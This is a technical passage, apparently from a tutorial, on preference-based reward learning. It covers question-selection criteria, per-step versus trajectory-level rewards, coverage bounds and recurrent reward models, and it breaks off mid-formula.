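In practice there are infinitely many candidate weight vectors. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, allow all those of length at most 1 and represent the posterior by 1,000 samples. They draw the samples with a Metropolis algorithm, which moves randomly through the space of weights and spends more time where the posterior is higher. Averages over the samples approximate averages over the posterior. Sampling becomes impractical when there are many parameters, which is one reason these methods usually use linear rewards.

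Limiting the length of the weight vector also limits how consistent the modelled person's answers can be, unless $\beta$ can vary. In their pilot study, Basu and colleagues therefore first estimated each user's weights, then collected new answers in other driving situations and searched several thousand values of $\beta$ for the one that made those answers most probable.

### Choosing the next question

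Many comparisons yield much less than one bit of information, so the algorithm's choice of comparisons matters. Finding the best sequence, where each comparison depends on the earlier answers, is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods optimise only the next comparison.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. When an answer arrives, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability of that answer under $w$. The total drops below 1, and the drop is the volume removed:

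$$V(\text{answer}) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the algorithm picks the pair of trajectories for which the less favourable answer still removes as much of the distribution over weights as possible. It searches over the starting position, the movements of the other cars and two sequences of controls for the person's car, rather than choosing from a fixed list. Because it searches over controls, both drives are physically possible.

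In a driving simulator, this method approached the true reward faster than methods that ignored earlier answers when choosing questions or did not synthesise their questions. Sadigh and colleagues also proved that choosing one question at a time needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95% as much volume.

But a question can remove the most volume without giving any information about the weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, proved that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself maximises the volume removed. Both answers have probability one half whatever the weights are, so either answer removes half the volume, and no question with two options can guarantee more. Yet the answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights, so after rescaling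 the posterior is unchanged.

They therefore choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(A \mid w)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(A \mid w))\big],$$

where $P(A \mid w)$ is the probability of choosing the first option and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probability $p$, measured in bits. The first term is large when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure even if the algorithm knew their weights. A good question is therefore hard for the algorithm to predict but easy for the person to answer.

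The following table applies both criteria to the two candidate passengers, again with equal prior probabilities. The middle columns give the probability that each passenger chooses the first trip.

| First trip compared with second | Minds braking more | Minds delay more | Volume removed by either answer, at least | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
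| 2 minutes shorter, 2 more hard brakes | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 5 minutes shorter, 5 more hard brakes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 minutes shorter, 2 fewer hard brakes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

Volume removal rules out the last question but rates the other three equally. Information gain favours the question comparing trips that differ by five minutes and five hard brakes, because the passengers have clear, opposite preferences between them.

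Information gain has no guarantee like the one for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues don't think this matters much, since a guarantee about volume implies little about how well the algorithm learns the weights. Information gain also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, for example for the time it takes to answer, the algorithm should stop when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty.

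The *APReL* library includes some alternatives to information gain for finding the best trajectory instead of the reward function. These can require fewer questions, but they may leave a weight uncertain if it doesn't affect which trajectory is best. Information gain is therefore the better choice for interpreting the weights.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, including driving on a highway, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. They drew true weights at random, simulated a noisy judge and repeated each experiment 100 times. For both criteria, they chose questions from the same set of 500,000 generated at random. They measured the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. By this measure, learning was faster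 with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated judge also made fewer mistakes on the questions chosen by information gain, especially the early ones.

Letting the judge answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, though information gain remained ahead. The model for this option has a threshold $\delta$ for noticing differences:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\delta + R(B) - R(A)\big)}.$$

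$P(B)$ has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, the researchers' value, our passenger would choose trip A with probability 0.35, trip B with 0.20 and "about equal" with 0.45. Comparing a trip with itself is no longer an optimal question for volume removal, because the algorithm now predicts that the passenger will probably call the two equal.

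The researchers then tested the methods with real people, 15 on the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question, and had to choose one option each time. On all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. On driving and tossing, they reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain. However, participants had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. People who haven't done this may give noisier answers.

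Demonstrations can supply the prior over the weights. In simulations with volume removal, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as comparisons alone when there were 30 of them for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one on the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give and poor ones concentrate the prior on the wrong weights. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, under their model and with questions chosen by information gain, collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order.

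Another 15 people trained the physical arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They did this once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and they thought the arm did the task better when trained with comparisons. Several of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In a new scene with the obstacle closer to the robot, the arm sometimes made no attempt to reach the goal. However, people did not find the method with comparisons significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

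Asking questions in batches reduces the waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh generate ten at a time, but the ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so answering one makes most of the others redundant. One of their remedies starts with the top 200 questions, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one and repeats this until ten remain. Because all the questions in a batch are chosen before any are answered, the person usually has to answer more questions in total. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also generates batches but uses information gain, because it has given consistently better results than volume removal.

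### If every answer were correct

Suppose the person always chooses the option with the higher return. Choosing trajectory A over trajectory B then implies that $w^\top x \ge 0$. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin. After several answers, the true weights must lie where all the half-spaces overlap. This feasible region is a cone, so the answers can narrow down the direction of the weights but not their length.

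For the passenger, the direction of the weights depends only on how many minutes are as bad as one hard brake. The true number is four, and a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate it closely.

| Choice | Answer | One hard brake is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 6 extra minutes or 2 hard brakes | minutes | more than 3 minutes |
| 5 extra minutes or 1 hard brake | brake | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 9 extra minutes or 2 hard brakes | brakes | 3 to 4.5 minutes |
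| 15 extra minutes or 4 hard brakes | minutes | 3.75 to 4.5 minutes |

With two features, the algorithm can ask about a value near the middle of the remaining range, but with more features the remaining region has many sides and no obvious middle. Shi and Knox therefore use cutting-plane methods from convex optimisation, which find a central point of the region and cut through it, so that either answer removes a substantial part.

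They begin with a box that contains all allowed weights. If the designer has defined every feature so that more is better, each weight can range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it can range from −1 to 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. The algorithm computes a centre of the current region. One option is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the boundaries. Another is the volumetric centre, which takes more account of the region's volume.
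2. It picks a plane through the origin and this centre and constructs two imaginary trajectories whose feature difference is perpendicular to the plane.
3. The person chooses one of them, and the algorithm discards the part of the region on the wrong side of the plane.

Like EARS, the method needs no real trajectories, so its questions can cover any trade-off and use round numbers, which are easier to read.

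For $n$ features, the method needs on the order of $n \log \kappa$ questions, where $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the radius of the initial box and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With two features, a radius of 1 and an error of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 200 and $n\log_2\kappa$ is about 15. Reducing the error to 0.001 raises this to about 22. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so the actual number of questions may differ, but it grows slowly as the required precision increases. No method could do much better, because the region's volume has to shrink by a factor of roughly $(R/\epsilon)^n$ and no method can guarantee that a single answer will remove more than half of it.

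### Contradictory answers

Shi and Knox describe their feasible region as free of conflicts. Every cut passes through the interior of the region, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. This guarantees that the recorded answers are consistent with one another, but they may still be wrong.

Suppose the passenger wrongly answers the question about six minutes and two hard brakes, which the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$ predicts will happen 40% of the time. The algorithm then permanently rules out every value of three minutes or more per hard brake, including the true value of four. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate will approach three from below, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake. A person who answers each question correctly 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of answering ten questions without such an error.

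The risk grows as the method nears the answer, because it asks about options that are nearly equal. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a passenger who must say whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but no passenger could answer it reliably. Since Shi and Knox construct their trajectories, they can enlarge the differences. Our passenger would choose 15 extra minutes over four hard brakes only 55% of the time, but 150 extra minutes over 40 hard brakes 88% of the time. But few passengers have taken a trip like that, and their dislike of braking may not grow in proportion to the number of brakes.

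Contradictions can become visible if the comparisons come from an existing dataset or if the algorithm repeats a question. The 100 people who compared trips disagreed on both questions. If their answers are treated as error-free answers from one person, the 73 choices of the shorter trip imply that delay is bad, and the other 27 imply that it is good. Only a weight of zero on minutes satisfies both. Logistic regression instead uses the disagreement to estimate the size of the weight. If 90 people had chosen the shorter trip, the weight would have been −0.44 per minute instead of −0.2.

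## Scoring single steps or whole trajectories

Logistic regression takes one list of numbers for each trajectory, and the designer decides how to compute them. In the passenger's reward, the numbers are minutes and hard brakes, each summed over the steps of the trip. They could also be quantities defined only for the whole trip, such as the car's closest approach to a cyclist. The choice affects which preferences the reward can represent, how an agent trains on it, how much data is needed to learn the reward and what the weights mean.

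### What each level can express

Under a per-step reward, a trajectory's score is its return,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps. A trajectory-level reward can be any function of the whole sequence. In its linear form it is $R(\tau) = w^\top \Psi(\tau)$, where the list $\Psi(\tau)$ may contain totals but also minima, maxima and final values. Every per-step reward is therefore also a trajectory-level reward, but many trajectory-level rewards are not sums over steps.

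*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and describes a trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair. The trajectory's score is the sum of its per-step rewards, $\bar r^\top x$, where $x$ lists the visit counts and $\bar r$ lists the rewards. Two trajectories with the same counts therefore get the same score, whatever the order of the visits. In the passenger's trip B, the return would be −4.4 whether the two hard brakes came in consecutive minutes or ten minutes apart. If a passenger finds two hard brakes in a row worse than two separate ones, no per-step reward on these features can represent that preference.

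Trajectory features can describe such preferences directly. Closest approach is the smallest distance to another road user at any step, $\min_t d_t$. Peak jerk is the largest value of $|j_t|$, where $j_t$ is the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. Suppose one ten-minute trip stays 3 metres from everyone except for one minute at half a metre from a cyclist, while another stays at 1.5 metres throughout. Adding up the distances once per minute gives 27.5 for the first trip and 15 for the second, although many passengers would remember the first as the dangerous one. Closest approach is 0.5 metres for the first trip and 1.5 metres for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

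A per-step reward could also rank this pair correctly if it were a steep function of distance, for example a penalty of 1 for every minute spent closer than a metre. But these penalties would still add up, so two similar close passes would be penalised twice as much as one. A passenger who judges a trip by its worst moment would not rate it lower because of the second pass.

### A preference that no sum can represent

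Suppose a trajectory has two steps, and at each step the car is either near another car or far from it. Which one it is depends on the other traffic, so the car's own actions are the same in all four possible trajectories. A person who judges a trajectory by its worst moment scores it 0 if the car is never near another car and −2 if it is near one at least once.

| Trajectory | Worst-moment score | Sum of step rewards | Sum with one remembered bit |
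|---|---|---|---|
| far, far | 0 | $r_1(\text{far}) + r_2(\text{far})$ | 0 + 0 |
| far, near | −2 | $r_1(\text{far}) + r_2(\text{near})$ | 0 − 2 |
| near, far | −2 | $r_1(\text{near}) + r_2(\text{far})$ | −2 + 0 |
| near, near | −2 | $r_1(\text{near}) + r_2(\text{near})$ | −2 + 0 |

For generality, suppose the reward can differ between the two steps, with $r_1$ for the first and $r_2$ for the second. The person prefers (far, far) to (far, near). Both sums contain $r_1(\text{far})$, so $r_2(\text{far})$ must be larger than $r_2(\text{near})$. Adding $r_1(\text{near})$ to both sides puts (near, far) above (near, near). But the person is indifferent between those two, so no per-step reward fits these preferences.

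An algorithm can still fit a per-step reward to this person's choices. Suppose the person compares all six pairs equally often and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. The best fit is a penalty of about 0.87 for each near step. The fitted reward predicts that the person prefers (far, far) to (far, near) 71% of the time, and (far, near) to (near, near) equally often. The true figures are 88% and 50%. Anyone who reads the penalty literally will conclude that a second near moment is as bad as the first. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the penalty.

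Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes the model. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the car was near at any earlier step and 0 otherwise. The reward is −2 when the car is near and $m_t = 0$, and zero otherwise. The last column of the table shows the sums of these rewards, which match the worst-moment scores exactly. With measured distances, a running minimum replaces the bit. The reward is then the distance at the first step and the change in the minimum at each later step, so the rewards sum to the closest approach.

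In the same way, any trajectory-level reward becomes a per-step reward if the state includes the entire history, though the state then grows at every step. The designer can choose what to remember, as here, or a recurrent or attention model can learn what to remember from the preference answers.

The agent also has to observe the remembered bit, because the best policy for a trajectory-level reward generally depends on the history, as Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Once the car has been near another car, it loses no further reward by staying there, because the reward depends only on the worst moment. A passenger who objects to this isn't judging by the worst moment alone, so the reward should also penalise total time spent near other cars.

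### Training a policy on each level

With a per-step reward, an agent can use standard reinforcement learning. If the environment has few states and known dynamics, value iteration finds the best policy. It goes backwards from the last step, one step at a time, computing the highest return available from each state. This works because the best way to continue depends only on the present state. In larger problems, the agent learns by trial and error, and a reward at every step gives it feedback soon after each action.

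Novoseller and colleagues base their method on this. Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the environment's dynamics and another over the rewards of all state–action pairs. In each round it draws two sets of dynamics and rewards, computes the best policy for each by value iteration, runs both policies and gets a preference between the two trajectories. It uses this preference to update the distributions. For a version that assumes the probability of a preference is linear in the difference in score, they proved that the average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time.

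A trajectory-level reward fits more naturally with trajectory optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of controls with the highest score. The algorithm needs a model to predict what each sequence will do, but it never has to divide the score among the steps. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a robot that plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets of different value to the user. Dividing the score would be pointless in this case, because all that matters is where the ball goes.

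The mini-golf study also shows that scoring whole trajectories does not by itself make a reward flexible. Under a linear reward, the best shot was always near a corner of the region the robot could reach, wherever the user's favourite target was. A Gaussian process, which can fit curved functions, predicted users' answers significantly better after the same 15 questions.

If no model of the environment is available, the agent can receive the trajectory's score as a single reward at the end of the episode. Standard algorithms accept such a reward, but they have to work out which earlier actions led to it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes this difficulty in long chains of reasoning by language models, where networks trained to predict eventual success from final results alone may give nearly the same prediction for every early step.

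When a person cares about the whole trajectory, a sum of step scores can be a poor substitute, as Emadi shows with a simple calculation. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, an average of 99 are correct, but the chance that all of them are is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The difference can reverse the choice between two driving policies. Suppose the first policy has a 1% chance of being near another car at each of 100 steps, independently. The second keeps its distance on 98% of trips and stays near another car throughout the other 2%. The first averages one near step per trip and the second averages two, so an additive penalty favours the first. But the first comes near another car on 63% of trips, compared with 2% for the second, so a passenger who judges by the worst moment would much prefer the second.

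### Reading the result

A person can draw a per-step reward as a map that shows a number for each place, speed or action, and look for values that seem wrong. Novoseller and colleagues call reward models of this kind relatively interpretable. However, a task with 100 states and four actions has 400 such values, and each comparison constrains only one weighted sum of them.

A trajectory-level reward usually has fewer weights than a step-level one, and each applies to something people can name. If each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2, a weight of 0.5 per metre of closest approach means a passenger would accept 2.5 extra minutes for one more metre of clearance at the tightest moment. Readers can't tell from this weight which action brought the car so close.

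The two levels also need different recordings. A per-step reward can score any stretch of behaviour, so people can compare short clips and the algorithm can apply the result to whole trips, though trips of unequal length need some care. A whole-trajectory reward may depend on something like the closest approach during the trip, which can't be determined from a ten-second clip, so people have to see the whole trip or at least a summary of it.

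### Coverage of trajectories and coverage of steps

Often the designer has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. A reward learned from them is trustworthy for a new policy only if the recordings include enough behaviour like that policy's. Theorists call this coverage and measure it with a ratio, at either level:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{data}}(\tau)}.$$

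In the first ratio, $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and the denominator is the same probability for the recorded data. The second ratio compares the probabilities of entire trajectories. A large ratio means that the policy often does something that is rare in the data.

The ratio for trajectories can be much larger. Suppose the state is always the same, the recorded driver picks between two actions by tossing a coin at each step, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the driver, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. But the driver takes it 20 times in a row with probability $1/2^{20}$, so over 20 steps $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576.

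Zhan and colleagues gave a guarantee for rewards defined on whole trajectories. Their algorithm keeps every candidate reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose lowest score under these rewards is highest. It measures scores relative to some reference behaviour, because comparisons determine only differences in score. In the worst case, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to $C_{\text{traj}}$.

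They also proved that good coverage of steps is not always enough, even if a trajectory's true reward is the sum of its step rewards. Their example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and only the last two steps matter. The recordings contain $a$ followed by $b$, and $b$ followed by $a$, but never the same action twice. Every recorded trajectory therefore totals 1, whether the reward is 1 for each $a$ or 1 for each $b$. No number of comparisons between these trajectories can distinguish the two rewards, yet taking $a$ twice earns 2 under the first and 0 under the second.

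Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that coverage of states and actions does suffice if the recordings come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. This excludes the example of Zhan and colleagues, where the last action depended on the one before. A driver who tossed a coin each time would sometimes take $a$ twice, and comparisons involving those trajectories would distinguish the two rewards.

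In the basic version of the result, each of $n$ recorded trajectories comes with its total reward. The algorithm chooses the per-step reward $\hat r$ whose totals fit best in the least-squares sense. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the true reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same under the learned reward. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The returns lie between 0 and 1.

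The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$ rather than with $C_{\text{traj}}$. In the coin-tossing example, these two quantities are similar at ten steps (2,000 and 1,024), but they are 16,000 and about a million at 20 steps, and 250,000 and about $10^{15}$ at 50 steps.

### Why the errors cannot hide

This is hard to prove because errors can cancel. A learned reward might be far too high in the first half of every trajectory and far too low in the second half. Its totals would still match the data, but a new policy might combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another, whose errors might not cancel.

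The Markov assumption limits how this can happen. Look at all the recorded trajectories that pass through one state $s$ at a given step. Once $s$ is fixed, what came before it is independent of what comes after, so the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total error} \mid s) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{error before } s \mid s) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error from } s \text{ on} \mid s).$$

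If the total error is almost always small, both terms on the right must be small. The error before $s$ is therefore nearly the same for every route to $s$, and the error after $s$ nearly cancels it for every continuation. Swapping one route or continuation for another therefore changes the total error very little.

This argument can fail only at states that the recordings rarely reach. The new policy reaches those states at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as the recordings do, so they are rare for it too. Most of its trajectories therefore visit only states where the errors are stable, and applying the argument step by step shows that its total error is small. The error bound grows by a power of $H$ rather than by a factor that multiplies at every step.

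Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then concerns the difference in return between two policies and has an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. The factor is exponential because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal options, so their choices provide little information about how unequal the options are. For $V = 5$, the factor exceeds 100,000. The bound shows how the amount of data needed grows with trajectory length, but it is unsuitable for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

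*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact estimate of how many trajectories are needed when each has only one label. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and coverage is good, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labelled trajectories. The known lower bound for data with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a deterministic environment with two actions and one state per step, so it comes only from combining $H$ rewards into one label. Since a trajectory with step rewards has $H$ labels, the total number of labels is of the same order either way. The number of comparisons needed depends on $H$ in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the model of the answers.

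### Recovering the step rewards

These guarantees from Jia and colleagues and from Ren and Xie assume that the true reward is a sum over steps. They concern the value of policies and do not show that the learned reward of any single step is correct. Suppose every car trip begins with pulling out and ends with parking. Adding 1 to the reward for pulling out and subtracting 1 from the reward for parking leaves every total unchanged. A car trained on either reward will drive equally well, but someone reading the altered reward would think that the passenger likes pulling out and dislikes parking.

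Ren and Xie define a coefficient that measures this problem. For each pair of candidate rewards $r$ and $r'$, they sum the squared differences between the step rewards and divide by the squared difference between the trajectory scores, with both quantities averaged over the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. For the two rewards in the parking example, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 0, so the coefficient is infinite. Their bound for additive rewards doesn't contain the coefficient, so an algorithm can learn an excellent policy from trajectory labels even when the step rewards remain undetermined.

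Emadi studied how many final results it takes to judge a single early step. An item passes through $H$ stages, for example in a factory, and a final inspection shows only whether it passes or fails. One wants to know whether stage $t$ worked properly or introduced an error, with all later stages operating the same in both cases. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the items are in the two cases right after stage $t$, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of this difference that can survive each later stage. When little of the difference is left at the end, the number of final results needed is at least

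$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a missed error. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of stages after $t$. Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which $n$ results can still reveal an error:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

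With a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the critical horizon is about 110 steps if 90% of the difference survives each step, but about 32 if 70% does. In the 90% case, doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps.

This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues. Emadi places the problem outside their conditions because its coverage ratios grow exponentially with the horizon. The two results also concern different questions. If the effect of an early step is almost gone by the end, misjudging that step hardly changes the expected outcome. In the example with 90% survival, an error 110 steps before the end changes the pass rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. That is negligible for someone who wants a policy with a high pass rate, but someone who wants to know which steps were valid still has no answer.

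Even for training, the early step may not stay negligible. Suppose a task has 50 steps and succeeds only if every step is right. If the other 49 steps are each right 90% of the time, getting the first step right raises the success rate from zero to 0.6%. Once training has brought each of those 49 steps to 99%, getting the first step right raises the success rate from zero to 61%.

Emadi proposes adding checkpoints, spaced evenly if every stage loses the same share of the signal. A 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$ has a critical horizon of about 47 stages, so it needs at least one intermediate check. Short clips can serve the same purpose when people compare behaviour, if they can judge a clip without seeing what follows.

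Worst-moment preferences can be harder still. Ren and Xie analyse tasks in which each step succeeds or fails and a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. If "far" counts as success, this is the worst-moment preference on a different scale. They prove that any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even if the environment is deterministic and $C_{\text{step}}$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, bringing the expected shortfall below one eighth can take more than 262,000 trajectories. The problem resembles opening a lock with 20 switches, where almost every setting fails and each failed attempt shows only that at least one switch is wrong.

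The algorithm needs exponentially more data because it has to discover which states and actions count as failures. If the designer already measures whether the car comes near another car, only one weight is left to fit, and logistic regression can fit it as easily as the penalty for a hard brake. A well-chosen trajectory feature can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

Other comparisons of step labels and final results are mixed. For chains of $n$ steps in which no step is redundant, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels that grows only as $n/\ln n$, and reports a measured advantage of 6.7 times for chains of 20 steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for agents that collect their own data, final results are almost as good as step rewards if some fixed dataset could cover all the policies under consideration.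 For some classes of reward function, though, learning from final results takes exponentially more episodes. The coverage condition is also demanding when the state contains the whole history, as it does when a language model writes text one token at a time, because covering the states then means covering the trajectories.

### Choosing a level

| Situation | Reward to use | Training and data |
|---|---|---|
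| The person cares about totals, such as time, fuel or number of hard brakes | Per-step reward | Standard reinforcement learning with a reward at every step; people can compare clips |
| The person judges by a worst moment or a one-off event that sensors can detect | Per-step reward with a remembered bit or running minimum | The same, but the agent must also see the remembered quantity |
| The person judges the overall result, and a model can predict what the controls will do | Trajectory-level reward with a few named features | Trajectory optimisation; people compare whole trajectories |
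| The person judges the overall result, and no model is available | Trajectory-level reward, given once at the end | Practical for short episodes; for long ones, look for something to remember that turns the score into a sum |
| Success requires every step to be right, and nobody knows in advance what counts as a mistake | Per-step scores for validity | Ask about single steps or add checkpoints; final results alone may require exponentially many trajectories |
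| The aim is to learn which moments the person likes or dislikes | Per-step reward | Compare short, varied clips; a good policy is not evidence that the step rewards are right |

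## Rewards that depend on earlier events

A per-step reward can represent a judgement about the worst moment if the state includes one remembered bit, but the designer has to know what that bit should record. A reward model can instead learn what to remember from people's answers. It still scores every step, but each score depends on earlier events as well as the present state and action. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian.

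Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write a trajectory's score as

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The hidden state $h$ summarises what has happened so far, and the function $\delta$ updates it at every step. Suppose the passenger finds each hard brake worse than the last, so that the first lowers the score by 0.8, the second by 1.6 and so on. The hidden state is then the number of hard brakes so far, and trip B scores −0.2 × 14 − 0.8 − 1.6 = −5.2 instead of −4.4.

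The hidden state can represent something in the world that the person sees but the recorded state leaves out, or something in the person, such as a mood or a tendency to judge an experience by its peak and its end. The mathematics is the same in both cases. However, the formula assumes that the hidden state has no effect on later events. For example, it can describe a passenger's growing annoyance only if the passenger doesn't act on it, such as by grabbing the wheel.

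### Learning what to remember

Early and colleagues treat the problem as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels apply to bags of items instead of single items. A trajectory is a bag and its steps are the instances. The algorithm receives the return of the whole bag and has to infer the reward of each instance. To carry information from step to step, they use an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that updates a short list of numbers as it processes a sequence. They compare three designs:

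1. The first, which already existed, predicts the return from the final hidden state. It produces no step rewards, so the researchers take the change in predicted return from one step to the next.
2. The second computes a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds these rewards up.
3. The third does the same, but the part that computes the reward also receives the features of the current step directly. The hidden state then only has to hold information about the past.

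A fourth network, which has no memory, serves as the baseline. The researchers tested all four on five simulated tasks, each with a reward that depends on information missing from the recorded state.

| Task | How the agent earns reward | What the state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in a treasure zone, which costs 1 per step up to step 50 and earns 1 per step afterwards | The time |
| Moving | Staying inside a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position |
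| Key | Being in the treasure zone after visiting a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, which pays more the longer the agent has charged | The charge level |
| Lunar Lander | Spending 50 steps on a landing pad, then taking off and hovering | The number of steps spent on the pad |

The memoryless network predicted returns badly, with a mean squared error of 7.8 on the Key task, against 0.36 to 0.49 for the three recurrent designs. The first design predicted returns best on this task, but its step rewards were hardly better than the memoryless network's, with an error of 0.010 against 0.011. The second and third designs had step-reward errors of 0.002 and 0.001. Training penalised the first design only for errors in the final total, so its intermediate predictions did not have to be right.

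Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let the agents observe the learned hidden state. The third design produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they beat agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned versions were easier to learn from. Agents that had the true reward but could not observe any hidden state did poorly. The Lunar Lander results are less reliable because the researchers kept only the best five of ten models for each design. Many of the rest had become stuck early in training.

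The researchers limited the hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it. For the best model of the third design, the Key plot showed separate groups of points for having and not having the key. On Timer, the points lay along a curve in order of time, with a sparse stretch around step 50, where the treasure changes from bad to good. Lunar Lander showed a similar gap at 50 steps on the pad. The researchers also fed in hand-designed trajectories. In one, the agent moved in and out of the charging zone, and the hidden state changed with the charge level.

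These plots show that a recurrent reward can be interpretable under favourable conditions. The researchers knew what the hidden state should contain and that two numbers were enough to hold it. Nobody knows this in advance when the preferences come from a real person. The points in the Key plot were also split by the agent's horizontal position, reflecting where it had started, although this has no effect on the reward. A reader who didn't know the true reward might have mistaken the split for a preference.

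The labels also made the task easier, because the models learned from returns computed with the true reward function, and an exact return contains far more information than a comparison. In nearly all the tests, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the third design did as badly as the memoryless network with correct labels. But the experiments included no comparisons or human judges. Using comparisons requires replacing the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss.

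If the designer knows the structure of the task, the memory can be readable from the start. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. For the Key task, two states would be enough to record whether the agent has the key. The agent observes the automaton's state along with the environment's. The automaton also replaces the human judge, ranking trajectories by how many subgoals they complete in the right order and how close they finish to the next subgoal. The method therefore suits tasks with a known specification and cannot be used to learn what a person cares about.

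### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn from comparisons and allow some moments to count more than others. For two segments $A$ and $B$ of $H$ steps each, their model is

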